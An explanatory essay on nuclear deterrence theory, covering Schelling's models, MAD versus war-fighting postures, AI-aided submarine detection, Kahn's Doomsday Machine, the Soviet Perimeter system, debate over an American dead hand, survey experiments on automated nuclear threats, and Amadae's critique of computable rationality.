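A short calculation shows where the game changes. Let h be the payoff from a successful surprise attack, −h the victim's payoff, and P the chance that a rival who means to wait attacks anyway. A state that waits can expect (1 − P) − Ph, and one that attacks can expect (1 − P)h. Waiting is better as long as

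P < 1 − h

With h at 0.5, the limit is 50 percent. If a successful first strike were worth 0.9, almost as much as peace, the limit would be 10 percent.

Schelling wanted to know whether fear would compound, with each side growing more dangerous because the other was afraid. In this version it does not. If both sides know the two probabilities and both are below the limit, each can see that neither has a reason to attack, and the other side's fear does not create one. If either probability is above the limit, both sides attack.

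In deterrence models that include warning systems, each side's fear of attack can increase the other's. A state that expects an attack may require less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to fire on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and may also require less evidence. This cycle may stabilize or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts. Both governments may be acting rationally throughout, given the sensors they have.

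In this model, a state also has a reason to help protect its enemy. If a first strike achieves surprise with probability Q, the limit becomes 1 − Qh. With h at 0.9, lowering Q from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit from 10 to 55 percent. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and who should each be willing to buy the other a padlock if he cannot afford one.

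Amadae, a political theorist, models the same problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each superpower prefers victory to mutual security, and cites Schelling as an example of this approach. But Schelling's initial payoff table ranks peace above a successful attack, and he reached a Prisoner's Dilemma only by adding a high risk of irrational attack. Amadae notes that preferences like those in her table are an aggressor's. If neither state is an aggressor, reassurance and better-protected forces may be enough to keep the peace, but a state facing an aggressor has to ensure that the aggressor would lose more than it gained by attacking.

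### How large a threat is enough

Suppose an attacker gains G if the victim does not retaliate and loses L if it does. If r is the chance of retaliation, the attacker's average result is

(1 − r) × G − r × L

Not attacking is worth zero, so an attack is a bad bet when this sum is negative, which happens when

r > G / (G + L)

With G at 10 and L at 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. The loss is so large that a threat can deter an attacker who thinks it is 99 percent likely to be empty.

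The figure assumes that the attacker loses nothing by waiting and that retaliation would be devastating. If the attacker's leaders expect to lose W by waiting, perhaps because they think the other side is about to strike, the required chance of retaliation becomes (G + W)/(G + L), or about 50 percent when W is 500. If W were zero but a first strike could destroy so many of the victim's weapons that L fell to 20, the required chance would be 33 percent.

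### The credibility problem

Even a 1 percent chance of retaliation may look hard to justify. Game theorists analyse a sequence of moves by backward induction, working out the last choice first and then the one before it. In a nuclear war between two states, the victim chooses last, deciding whether to retaliate. Suppose it has already lost 1,000, and if it retaliates it would lose another 50 from further strikes and fallout. Retaliation cannot undo the attack, so a government that cares only about future results will not retaliate. The attacker can predict this, so it sets r at zero, attacks and gains 10.

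A threat to retaliate is useful only because it might prevent an attack, so once the attack has happened, the threat has failed. Amadae compares the threat to a prisoner's promise to stay silent, which the prisoner has no reason to keep when the time comes.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment. A billionaire offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and by the afternoon you would have no reason to. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it. According to Amadae, Kavka concluded that a rational person could not form the intention.

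In nuclear deterrence, retaliating corresponds to drinking the toxin, and preventing an attack corresponds to receiving the million dollars. Kavka also wrote about the moral side of this problem in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. If a defender knows that retaliation would be wrong, intending to retaliate seems wrong too, yet that intention may prevent a terrible attack without harming anyone.

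The comparison is imperfect because the billionaire pays only for a real intention, while an enemy sees only outward signs such as submarines, exercises and published doctrine, so a government can bluff. The enemy also has to consider that some people might retaliate without making the calculation described above. Leaders might act out of anger or duty, and a British submarine crew might follow a prime minister's handwritten letter. To attack safely, the enemy would need to be more than 99 percent sure that nobody with working weapons would fire them.

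### Making the threat believable

A state could try to remove the final decision, whether to retaliate, by building a machine that does so automatically. Other proposals leave that decision to people but change the risks or the rewards.

Schelling's best-known proposal is the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state can threaten to create a situation in which all-out war might start through a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misunderstanding, rather than threaten to start one deliberately. The threat is believable because neither government fully controls what would happen. Schelling described Western troops in Europe as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of general war rising as the enemy advanced from one to the next.

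A leader cannot raise this risk by announcing that the chance of war has risen from 2 percent to 7 percent. The state has to do something that makes everyone less certain of keeping control, such as expanding the fighting or introducing a new weapon. If the enemy goes ahead despite a 5 percent chance of all-out war, both sides have 19-to-1 odds of escaping it. Under the deterrence condition, that risk is enough to deter an enemy that would lose more than 19 times what it hopes to gain.

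States that run this risk repeatedly, however, will probably end up in an all-out war. Ten independent crises, each with a 5 percent risk, carry about a 40 percent chance of at least one such war. Schelling warned that surviving a crisis does not show that it was safe, any more than surviving one turn of Russian roulette does. His argument also implies that better safeguards against false alarms make everyone safer in a given crisis but remove some of the danger that discourages states from starting one.

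Reputation gives a state a different reason to carry out a threat. When the same states face each other repeatedly, punishing one attack may prevent another. This reasoning works well for small clashes and trade disputes. It is less convincing for a nuclear war that leaves no later conflicts to deter, though a state that had suffered one limited nuclear strike might well retaliate to prevent a second.

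#### Assured retaliation

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. As a strategy, it means protecting enough weapons to maintain that condition and keeping them in reserve to deter nuclear attack.

Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee the ability to retaliate, because a state with a large arsenal can still lose most of it in a surprise attack. Many Western politicians and strategists in the 1950s assumed that nuclear rivals were like two scorpions in a bottle, neither able to kill the other without dying itself. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, questioned this assumption in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.

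Schelling showed that disarmament can make a first strike more tempting, even though smaller arsenals could do less damage in a war. Suppose a state needs ten surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 200 missiles and the attacker fires one at each target, about 100 will survive. If a treaty cuts both sides to 15, only seven or eight will survive, which is too few to deter an attack.

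Mutual assured destruction (MAD) ensures that the victim of a nuclear attack can retaliate, but doesn't explain why it would want to. A supporter can answer that even a small doubt about whether the victim would hold back is enough to deter the attacker. This answer is strong when a state is protecting its own cities, but weaker when it is protecting an ally, because the enemy has more reason to doubt that a government would sacrifice its own cities for someone else's.

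#### Preparing to fight

Nuclear utilization targeting selection (NUTS) is a posture of preparing to fight, limit and prevail in a nuclear war. Planners look for strikes that a leader would have a reason to order. In the example above, the victim had no reason to retaliate against cities, because doing so raised its losses from 1,000 to 1,050. Striking the attacker's unused missiles might prevent some further damage, so backward induction would favour the strike. Advocates also want smaller nuclear options at each level of a conflict, so that the enemy cannot gain by escalating. Amadae connects this aim, called "escalation dominance", with the strategist Herman Kahn.

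This approach may make a threat more believable, but it also endangers the other side's ability to retaliate. A Russian planner cannot tell whether Washington means its accurate missiles for a second strike or a first. If the missiles increase the payoff from a surprise attack, they lower the limit in Schelling's model and give both sides more reason to attack early. Small nuclear strikes might also escalate. Amadae argues that no superpower can win a war against another because using even a hundred nuclear weapons could end civilization.

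Amadae also argues that NUTS had prevailed by 1980 and still governs American policy, while most citizens believe the country relies on MAD. NUTS and MAD can coexist, since a government may be unable to escape mutual destruction and still plan as if it could limit a war. She partly blames game theory for the war-fighting posture, though she names Schelling among the game theorists who favoured restraint.

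### Finding hidden forces

Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers are hard to destroy mainly because they are hard to find. Suppose a state has ten submarines on patrol, and an enemy has the same independent chance of locating each one. The last column assumes that an attack sinks 80 percent of the submarines it locates.

| Chance of locating each submarine | Chance of locating all ten | Chance of sinking all ten |
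|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 6% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |

Better sensors help the attacker much more when detection is already likely. Raising the chance of finding each submarine from 50 to 80 percent gives the attacker only an 11 percent chance of finding them all, but raising it to 95 percent increases that chance to about 60 percent. Even then, the attacker has about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one. If one submarine could inflict the loss of 1,000 in the deterrence example, attacking would still not be worthwhile if the attacker thought a surviving crew had more than about a 2.5 percent chance of retaliating. To retaliate, the crew would need to receive an order or already have instructions.

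The independence assumption makes the defender look safer than it is. Submarines of the same design share the same weaknesses, so one discovery about their noise or wakes might expose all of them, which would be another common-cause failure. If there were a 10 percent chance of such a discovery, the enemy's chance of finding all ten submarines would be at least 10 percent, even if its other methods found each one only half the time.

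AI might improve an attacker's odds by picking out faint signals in huge amounts of sensor data. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, concludes that combining AI-aided surveillance, swarms of long-range drones and very fast missiles could put even mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk". The attack might not need nuclear weapons, and the attacker might hope that the victim would hesitate to answer a conventional strike with a nuclear one.

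The amount of data is growing. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They report that SpaceX has more than 8,000 satellites in orbit, whereas governments operated fewer than 500 in the 1990s. They also report that a smartphone contacting a cell tower can exchange as many as 200 items of data, some of which brokers may sell, and that machine learning can find patterns in the routines of whole organisations. An enemy might therefore learn about nuclear forces from data about the people who run them.

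Shaw and colleagues point to Ukraine's attack on 1 June 2025, in which drones launched from civilian trucks struck five Russian airbases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. One base was 2,700 miles from the Ukrainian border. The raid showed that a state without nuclear weapons can attack part of a nuclear force deep inside a large country. The raid is weak evidence about submarines, because the bombers were parked at known airfields.

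Two former American officials disagreed in an interview with ChinaTalk about whether submarines can stay hidden. Chris McGuire, who worked on Russian nuclear arms at the State Department, said the United States cannot count on hiding such large vessels over the next five to ten years, since AI will need much less signal to find them. He would still keep the new Columbia-class submarines because he considers them too important to cancel. Pranay Vaddi did not think the oceans would soon become transparent enough to expose submarines. He expects a long competition in which AI also helps submarines avoid detection, and he thinks even a 10 percent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. Both were offering judgments, and neither gave a detection rate.

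A state can also protect its nuclear forces by attacking the enemy's sensors or corrupting the data they collect. According to the roundtable's introduction, militaries will probably try such measures. Finding a submarine or mobile missile launcher once is not enough, because it may have moved before a weapon arrives. To disarm a state completely, an attacker would have to track every target continuously and strike them all at nearly the same moment, with no chance to rehearse against the real force.

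Fear of detection can be dangerous even if the oceans stay opaque. Suppose officers receive a warning and believe there is a probability q that it is real. Launching on a false alarm would cost F, while waiting during a real attack would cost C, the value of the weapons and choices lost. Launching looks better when

q > F / (F + C)

If most of the force would survive an attack, C might be 10. With F at 1,000, leaders should then wait unless they are 99 percent sure the attack is real. If they think they would lose their whole deterrent by waiting and set C at 1,000, the threshold falls to 50 percent. In the earlier warning example, two agreeing sensors with a small chance of a shared fault gave a 49 percent probability of attack, just below this threshold.

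Strict backward induction would make C small, because retaliation cannot undo an attack. But a leader who plans to limit damage by hitting the enemy's remaining missiles has a reason to fire quickly, before losing the weapons needed to do so. War-fighting plans and vulnerable forces therefore reinforce each other's pressure on leaders to fire quickly.

According to the roundtable's introduction, states that fear for their forces may adopt launch on warning, lower their threshold for nuclear use, plan to strike first, or authorize field commanders in advance to fire. Each step would make their rivals less safe too. Vaddi could imagine governments agreeing in calmer times not to threaten one another's missile submarines, but he doubted that the United States would give up the ability to hunt them. It wants its rivals to have secure second-strike forces in peacetime, but it would want to find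 and destroy those forces in a nuclear war.

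## Automated retaliation and automated threats

A state can make a threat of retaliation believable by building a machine that carries it out without human approval. Strategists first discussed such machines as a way to deter a direct attack. More recently, political scientists have studied whether a state could use one offensively, to keep others from interfering while it seizes territory.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

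Herman Kahn described the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), part of which Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined that for $10 billion the United States could build a device that would destroy all human life. Engineers might bury it thousands of feet underground and link it to a computer receiving signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would kill himself and his whole population. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, this would seem to be the ideal deterrent against a direct attack.

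Kahn invented the Doomsday Machine to argue against it. Many people at the time thought any nuclear war would automatically destroy both sides, and he wanted to show where that idea led. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable, according to John Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's work. The Doomsday Machine is frightening and inexorable, but nobody could control it. If deterrence failed for any reason, Kahn wrote, the machine would kill too many people and do so "too automatically". He thought replacing the computer with human decision-makers would not be enough, because he doubted any country would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the entire world.

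He also expected an opponent to see the machine as the most provocative step short of an attack. He thought most leaders would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions that amounted to surrender, than buy one.

A variant, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", would also deter lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and a computer monitoring world events would blow up the world if the Soviets committed any of them. Kahn predicted that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. Each list would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a Doomsday Machine, so the two lists would almost certainly conflict.

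Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's former colleague at RAND, recalls in a book excerpt on the broadcaster WTTW's website that Stanley Kubrick borrowed Kahn's machine for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, the Soviet leader installs the machine before telling anyone about it, and it destroys the world after an American aircraft sent by a rogue commander drops a bomb that triggers it. The machine had no chance to deter anyone, because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it and believed in it.

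### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union later built a much less extreme system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". It was meant to ensure that Soviet forces could retaliate even if an American strike killed the country's leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe the first four of the steps below, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) supplies the last:

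1. Someone activated the system. Until then it did not monitor for an attack.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for evidence that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet territory.
3. If they found it, the system checked whether it still had a working communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a crew in a protected bunker.
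5. The crew launched small command rockets, which would fly across the country and initiate the launch of all the remaining missiles.

The accounts agree that Perimeter existed, that it checked for both an explosion and a loss of contact, and that at least one person remained in the launch chain. They differ about that person's role. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a lower-level official who receives the authority to launch, which suggests that the official could decide whether to do so. The Bulletin describes three officers who "were to launch" the rockets, which sounds more like a standing order. Perimeter kept a human in the loop if the crew could refuse to launch, but a crew under orders to fire whenever the conditions were met would have added little judgment, especially in a bunker with nobody left to consult.

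The current status of Russia's system is also uncertain. The Bulletin mentions reports that it is still in place, and Schwartz and Horowitz write that it may still be active in some form. Neither statement shows what it can do now or whether it uses machine learning.

Perimeter differed from an automatic response to warning because it waited for nuclear explosions. The false alarm of September 1983 would not have met its conditions, since nothing had exploded and the leaders were still in contact. Perimeter could also have made a hasty launch less likely. In the earlier calculation, leaders who expected to lose their whole deterrent if they waited would launch if they were more than 50 percent sure that an attack was real. If they were confident that, with Perimeter, most of their surviving missiles could still be fired after their deaths, the threshold could rise towards 99 percent.

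This benefit depends on the missiles surviving, because Perimeter protected the launch order, not the weapons. Its conditions were also less independent than they look. If a Soviet weapon had accidentally exploded near Moscow, the blast could have both triggered all the sensors and cut the link to the leadership. The crew would then have had to recognise the accident without being able to reach anyone who could explain it.

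### The debate over an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States needs a system of its own. They wrote that the country built its command system to respond to missiles launched from deep inside Soviet territory, which gave it time to react. They said Russian and Chinese modernization was shrinking that time, and pointed to hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and military AI. They called this "attack-time compression" destabilizing and feared that the existing system might be too slow for the president to make a considered decision and send out the order. They proposed a command system that used AI.

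Five years later, they returned to the subject in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They wrote that nobody knows whether the system would enable a president to make a timely and accurate decision after a launch or an explosion. They cited China's nuclear build-up, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and repeated nuclear threats, and North Korea's growing arsenal. These developments make an attack easier to imagine, but they do not by themselves give a president less time to decide.

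Luke O'Brien replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), that an American dead hand should remain a "dead issue". Tom Nichols of the Naval War College objected that removing people from the loop might cause an accidental launch and an unintended war. Depp and Scharre argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, published by War on the Rocks, that automated systems often lack the understanding of context that Petrov used to dismiss the Soviet alarm. They add that keeping people in the loop is not enough, because of automation bias.

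Schwartz and Horowitz cite failures of automation in other fields. Boeing's flight-control software caused fatal crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes. The market recovered, but a country could not undo a nuclear strike. Hackers might also start a war by triggering an automated system, or disable the system before a real attack. Schwartz and Horowitz think that designers could not fully explain the decisions of a machine-learning system, which would make its errors harder to foresee than those of a rule-based system like Perimeter.

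Much of the disagreement depends on what would trigger the system. A dead hand that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would not depend on missile warning, but it would not give the president more time before impact. One that responded to warning could act before the missiles landed, but it would be subject to all of the warning system's false alarms.

The United States could also respond to shrinking decision time by reducing the need for speed, for instance by building a communications network that could still reach its submarines after an attack. Britain already uses handwritten letters to its submarine commanders, rather than an algorithm, to do the job of a dead hand system.

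American officials have shown little interest in automating nuclear decisions. McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he was at the White House in 2021, he suggested a public promise not to let AI make them. He remembers Pentagon staff finding this odd and asking why anyone would want to do such a thing. Players in war games have been more willing to automate. The researcher Jacquelyn Schneider, interviewed in Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, described a crisis game in which some players handed launch authority to officers at missile sites. In many games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted algorithms to decide when to retaliate, but they usually gave few details of how this would work.

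### Deterrence against mistaken launch

An automated system could prevent some attacks, but it could also start a war by mistake. Let a be the yearly chance of an enemy attack without automation, s the share of those attacks that automation would prevent, and m the yearly chance that the system launches by mistake. If a mistaken launch does as much damage as an attack, automation lowers the total risk when

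m < s × a

Suppose the yearly risk of attack is 0.1 percent and an automated retaliation system halves it. The system then prevents one attack every 2,000 years on average, so it has to launch by mistake less often than that to do more good than harm.

| Yearly risk of attack without automation | Share of attacks prevented | Damage from a mistaken launch, compared with an attack | Mistaken launches must be rarer than |
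|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Half | Equal | One in 200 years |
| 0.1% | Half | Equal | One in 2,000 years |
| 0.1% | A tenth | Equal | One in 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | Half | Ten times as great | One in 20,000 years |
| 0.01% | Half | Equal | One in 20,000 years |

Nobody knows the true values, and it is hard to show that a system errs so rarely. The formula is still useful for comparing countries. Even a small chance of retaliation can deter, and an enemy of the United States already faces submarines it probably cannot find, so automation might prevent very few additional attacks. A state with vulnerable forces, or one that could lose its whole leadership in a single strike, might gain more. By this reasoning, the Soviet Union had a better case for Perimeter than the United States has for a similar system.

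The trigger largely determines m. A machine that fired on the false attack reports of 1979 and 1980 would have immediately failed to meet the one-in-2,000-years standard, but one that waited for explosions would not have fired.

A state could lower the risk by activating the system only in a crisis. Suppose that all the risk of attack falls in one month every ten years, and that the chance of attack in that month is 1 percent. If automation halves that chance, a system active only in that month can have up to a 0.5 percent, or one in 200, chance of a mistaken launch. A system left on for the whole decade would have to keep the average monthly chance of a mistaken launch below about one in 24,000. However, false signals are most likely during a crisis, and frightened leaders might activate the system too early.

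In the formula, the only change in the enemy's behaviour is that it makes fewer attacks. Kahn expected a rival to respond by building a machine of its own. If both sides had one, a mistaken launch by either machine would cause real explosions that triggered the other before anyone could explain the error.

According to Wohlstetter's compendium, Kahn considered a choice between an invulnerable system with a 1 percent risk of accidental war and an accident-proof one that a clever attack could defeat. Most people preferred the second. Assuming an accidental war and a clever attack would do equal damage, they were right if the chance of such an attack was below 1 percent.

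### An experiment with automated threats

Perimeter was defensive, but an automated launch system could also support an invasion. The invader could announce that a computer would launch an attack if anyone came to the victim's aid. This resembles Kahn's list of forbidden acts, but with a smaller punishment. It is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of Chicken, so that only the other driver can prevent a crash.

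Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether people would take such a threat more seriously. The scenario was set in 2030, after a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin controlled the decision to launch. In the other, he announced that AI would launch a weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants in both versions read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and those in the second also read that the automated system was switched on.

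| | Citizens, first survey | Citizens, second survey | Members of Parliament (MPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO intervened | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
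| Effect on support for using missiles or strike aircraft anyway | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Effect on the estimated chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the other two because a real system might well include an override.

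*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an essay for a wider audience, reports that automation made citizens over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons. The journal article gives 12.3 points for this belief in the first survey, and its figure of over 13 points is for accidents. The essay's figure may come from the second survey, since the essay describes a sample of over 1,000 citizens.

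The article's main text reports p-values instead of confidence intervals, but they allow rough estimates of the intervals. For the 12.3-point effect, p is below .001, so a 95 percent interval would be no wider than about 5 to 20 points. For the MPs, a p-value of about .02 implies an interval of roughly 1 to 17 points, assuming a two-sided test. Nine percent of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

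Strong opposition to using missiles or aircraft rose from 10.9 percent in the human version of the first survey to 20 percent in the automated one. But between 42 and 47 percent of participants supported military action despite the threat. Automation did not make people significantly more afraid of Russia in general or more willing to raise military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the human threat had already raised fear so much that automation could add little.

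The results for MPs are harder to explain. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, yet were less willing to intervene against the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when facing a new technology that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. MPs read both versions, so they may also have noticed which detail had changed and felt that they ought to respond to it, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little evidence of such effects in similar experiments.

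Because the researchers varied the threat and held the rest of the scenario constant, the experiment is good evidence that describing a threat as automated can change people's attitudes. It is much weaker evidence of what a government would do. A prime minister would have intelligence reports and military advisers and could consult allies, while the MPs were answering a questionnaire and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. The automated version also introduced AI, removed Putin from the decision and added a second public announcement, any of which might have affected the answers.

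The scenario also favoured Russia in one respect, because participants learned as a fact that the system existed and was switched on. A real opponent would have great difficulty proving this.

### Bluffing about automation

A state could falsely claim to have automated nuclear launch. If the claim frightened opponents, the state would get some of the benefit of automation without the risk of malfunction. Other states could not easily check the claim, because even a state with a real system would be unlikely to share its source code, for fear of revealing a weakness.

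A claim does not have to be fully believed to work. Suppose NATO officials think there is a 10 percent chance that Russian leaders would carry out a nuclear threat themselves, but a 90 percent chance that a computer would. If they think Russia's claim to have automated the decision is 25 percent likely to be true, the overall chance of nuclear use is

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

A claim that is probably false has tripled the risk they perceive. But if every state in this situation would make the claim whether or not it was true, the claim provides no information. Officials who had thought there was a 5 percent chance that Russia had such a system should still think so, which makes the overall risk 14 percent, only slightly more than the risk from a human decision.

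A state's claim that it has automated nuclear retaliation is more informative when lying would be risky or easy to expose. A leader who lies publicly puts his reputation at risk, and spies or intercepted messages might reveal the lie. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would also be more believable from a leader who distrusts his own military, or who is losing a war and willing to take big risks. A state could demonstrate its system, but a successful test would not prove that the system was connected to live missiles.

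A test also would not prove that the leader had no way to stop the machine. A state gains most if its leader keeps a secret override but its opponents think the launch cannot be cancelled. Opponents can work this out, so they may doubt even a state whose system has no override. If they conclude that the leader could intervene, they must again ask whether he would choose nuclear war, the question automation was supposed to settle.

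A state might instead stay vague about whether its system is active, which would create some fear with less risk to its reputation. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that NATO governments use war games to work out their responses before anyone makes such a threat. If they dismissed a true claim that the system was active and sent aircraft to defend Estonia, they could trigger a nuclear launch. Backing down in response to a false claim would show other states that they could get the same result without building the system.

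## Rational choice as computation: the argument and its critics

An automated launch system would replace a leader's decision with a procedure. Amadae argues in "Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan" that Cold War theorists had already made this change on paper. They treated rational choice as a procedure that a machine could follow without understanding it, an idea she calls computable rationality. Her argument has four steps:

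1. After the Second World War, theorists redefined human reason as following rules.
2. Following such rules takes no understanding, so people and machines become interchangeable.
3. Under these rules a threat of mutual destruction is not credible, because nobody would have a reason to carry it out. Strategists therefore favoured preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.
4. Command systems that combine people and computers put this view into practice. Each person carries out a procedure, and nobody has to grasp what the whole system is for.

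The "Leviathan" of the title is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, which people obey in return for protection. Amadae draws here on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that a nuclear-armed state cannot protect its citizens and so plays down how it plans to use its weapons. Deudney described how NUTS gradually displaced MAD. He expected a further stage, which he named DEAD ("Destructive-Entrusted Automation Devices"), because launch decisions would have to be made so quickly.

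Citizens may be less deceived than this account suggests. Weiner (2023) writes in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that Americans during the Cold War tended to embrace nuclear threats while finding the weapons distasteful or even repugnant.

### From reason to rule-following

Amadae takes much of her history from *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Paul Erickson and five co-authors. They describe how scholars in the two decades after World War II looked for rules that would fit any "rational actor", including chess players, business firms, the Mafia, computers and nuclear superpowers. Enlightenment thinkers had used "reason" to mean judgment and the forming of ideas, and ranked routine calculation far below it. The postwar scholars made calculation the model for all rational thought.

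Military problems drove much of this work. George Dantzig's linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits, helped with the logistics of operations such as the Berlin Airlift. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in 1944, wanted a complete set of instructions for each person in every possible situation. Erickson and his co-authors think that this style of rationality faded along with public worry about nuclear war. Amadae thinks it has spread, and points to economists, biologists and neuroscientists who now describe all behaviour as maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probability.

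Her four criteria for programmable rationality come from the Church–Turing thesis. According to this thesis, a simple idealised computer can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed instructions. A procedure qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- A finite list of exact instructions, written in a finite set of symbols, describes it completely.
- Anyone who carries it out without error gets the same result every time, in a limited number of steps.
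- A person could carry it out without a machine.
- That person would not need to understand it.

Long division meets all four, since a child can do it correctly without knowing why it works. The thesis is about calculation and does not imply that all good reasoning is calculation. Amadae finds that further claim in game theory, and quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who thought it "natural to model a rational player as a suitably programmed computing machine".

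She turns to two philosophers for the opposing view. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a rule does not by itself settle how to apply it. An officer with orders to report any attack must still decide whether one unexplained explosion counts as an attack. A second rule could define "attack", but someone would have to interpret that rule too. John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rulebook. His answers satisfy the people outside, though he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not the same as understanding.

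Even if Searle is right, a rational player in game theory can still understand what it is doing. The fourth criterion is about carrying out a calculation. Before the calculation starts, people have to decide what the players want and which choices they have, and the theory provides no method for doing this. In the strike-planning example, the value planners gave target B changed the whole assignment.

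Amadae replies that theorists also use game theory as a standard for how people ought to choose. Under that standard, two prisoners who stay silent because they promised to are irrational. A defender can answer that the payoffs should include the value the prisoners place on keeping promises. *The Calculus of Conviction*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, revises deterrence theory in this way, adjusting the payoffs for governments with strong religious motives. This method protects the theory from counterexamples but makes it less useful. If analysts can explain any behaviour by choosing suitable payoffs, they can predict very little until they know what a particular leader values.

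Economists and nuclear strategists also probably did not share a single theory of reason. Harrington and Downer argue that the two groups understand and justify their models of rational actors differently, so discoveries about human irrationality are more useful in economics than in strategy. Treating a state as one actor raises another problem. At RAND, the young economist Kenneth Arrow was assigned to write down a single ranking of Soviet citizens' preferences about nuclear war. The assignment partly inspired his proof that no voting rule for three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. A government whose members each have consistent preferences may therefore have no consistent preferences as a group.

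Historians disagree about how much game theory influenced officials. Amadae cites Richard Ned Lebow, who thought Schelling's ideas had considerable influence on policymakers, and the sceptics Marc Trachtenberg, Richard Betts and Francis Gavin. She answers that game theory mattered as a way of thinking, even when nobody drew up a payoff table. This defends the historical claim but weakens the philosophical claim that rational choice is computation, because a general habit of weighing costs and benefits is not a finite list of exact instructions, and a person needs judgment to apply it.

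Amadae acknowledges that by the 1960s RAND's own staff had lost faith in game theory because it had not produced a science of war. She notes that the Pentagon still set up an agency for studies and gaming. But a war game in which officers play the leaders depends on the players' judgment, which a computable procedure is supposed to make unnecessary. She also says that a 1977 RAND report by Jack Snyder treated the American security state as a model rational actor, but the report is best known for warning that Soviet leaders might not think about limited nuclear war as American theorists did.

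### Whether the theory favours fighting

Amadae grants that Thomas Schelling, Robert Jervis and Steven Brams were fluent in game theory and still favoured restraint. They hoped for arms reductions in stages, with each side monitoring the other. In her book *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae writes that mutual assured destruction (MAD) should have won the debate, since both superpowers faced destruction and wanted to avoid it. But she maintains that nobody has successfully defended MAD within game theory, because a rational victim of an attack would not retaliate.

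An attacker can rely on that conclusion only if sure of it, and in the earlier example a 1 percent chance of retaliation was enough to deter. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" depends on this kind of doubt, which comes from panic and accident rather than from anyone's instructions. A War on the Rocks article on Schelling and AI argues that faster decisions, disinformation and vulnerable networks will add randomness to future crises.

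The credibility objection also applies to NUTS. If no superpower could win a nuclear war against another, as Amadae believes, a threat to fight one is no more credible than a threat to retaliate, and a consistent theorist should reject both. NUTS is more credible only if a nuclear war could stay limited. Game theory cannot show whether it would, because that depends on weapons, communications and the people in charge.

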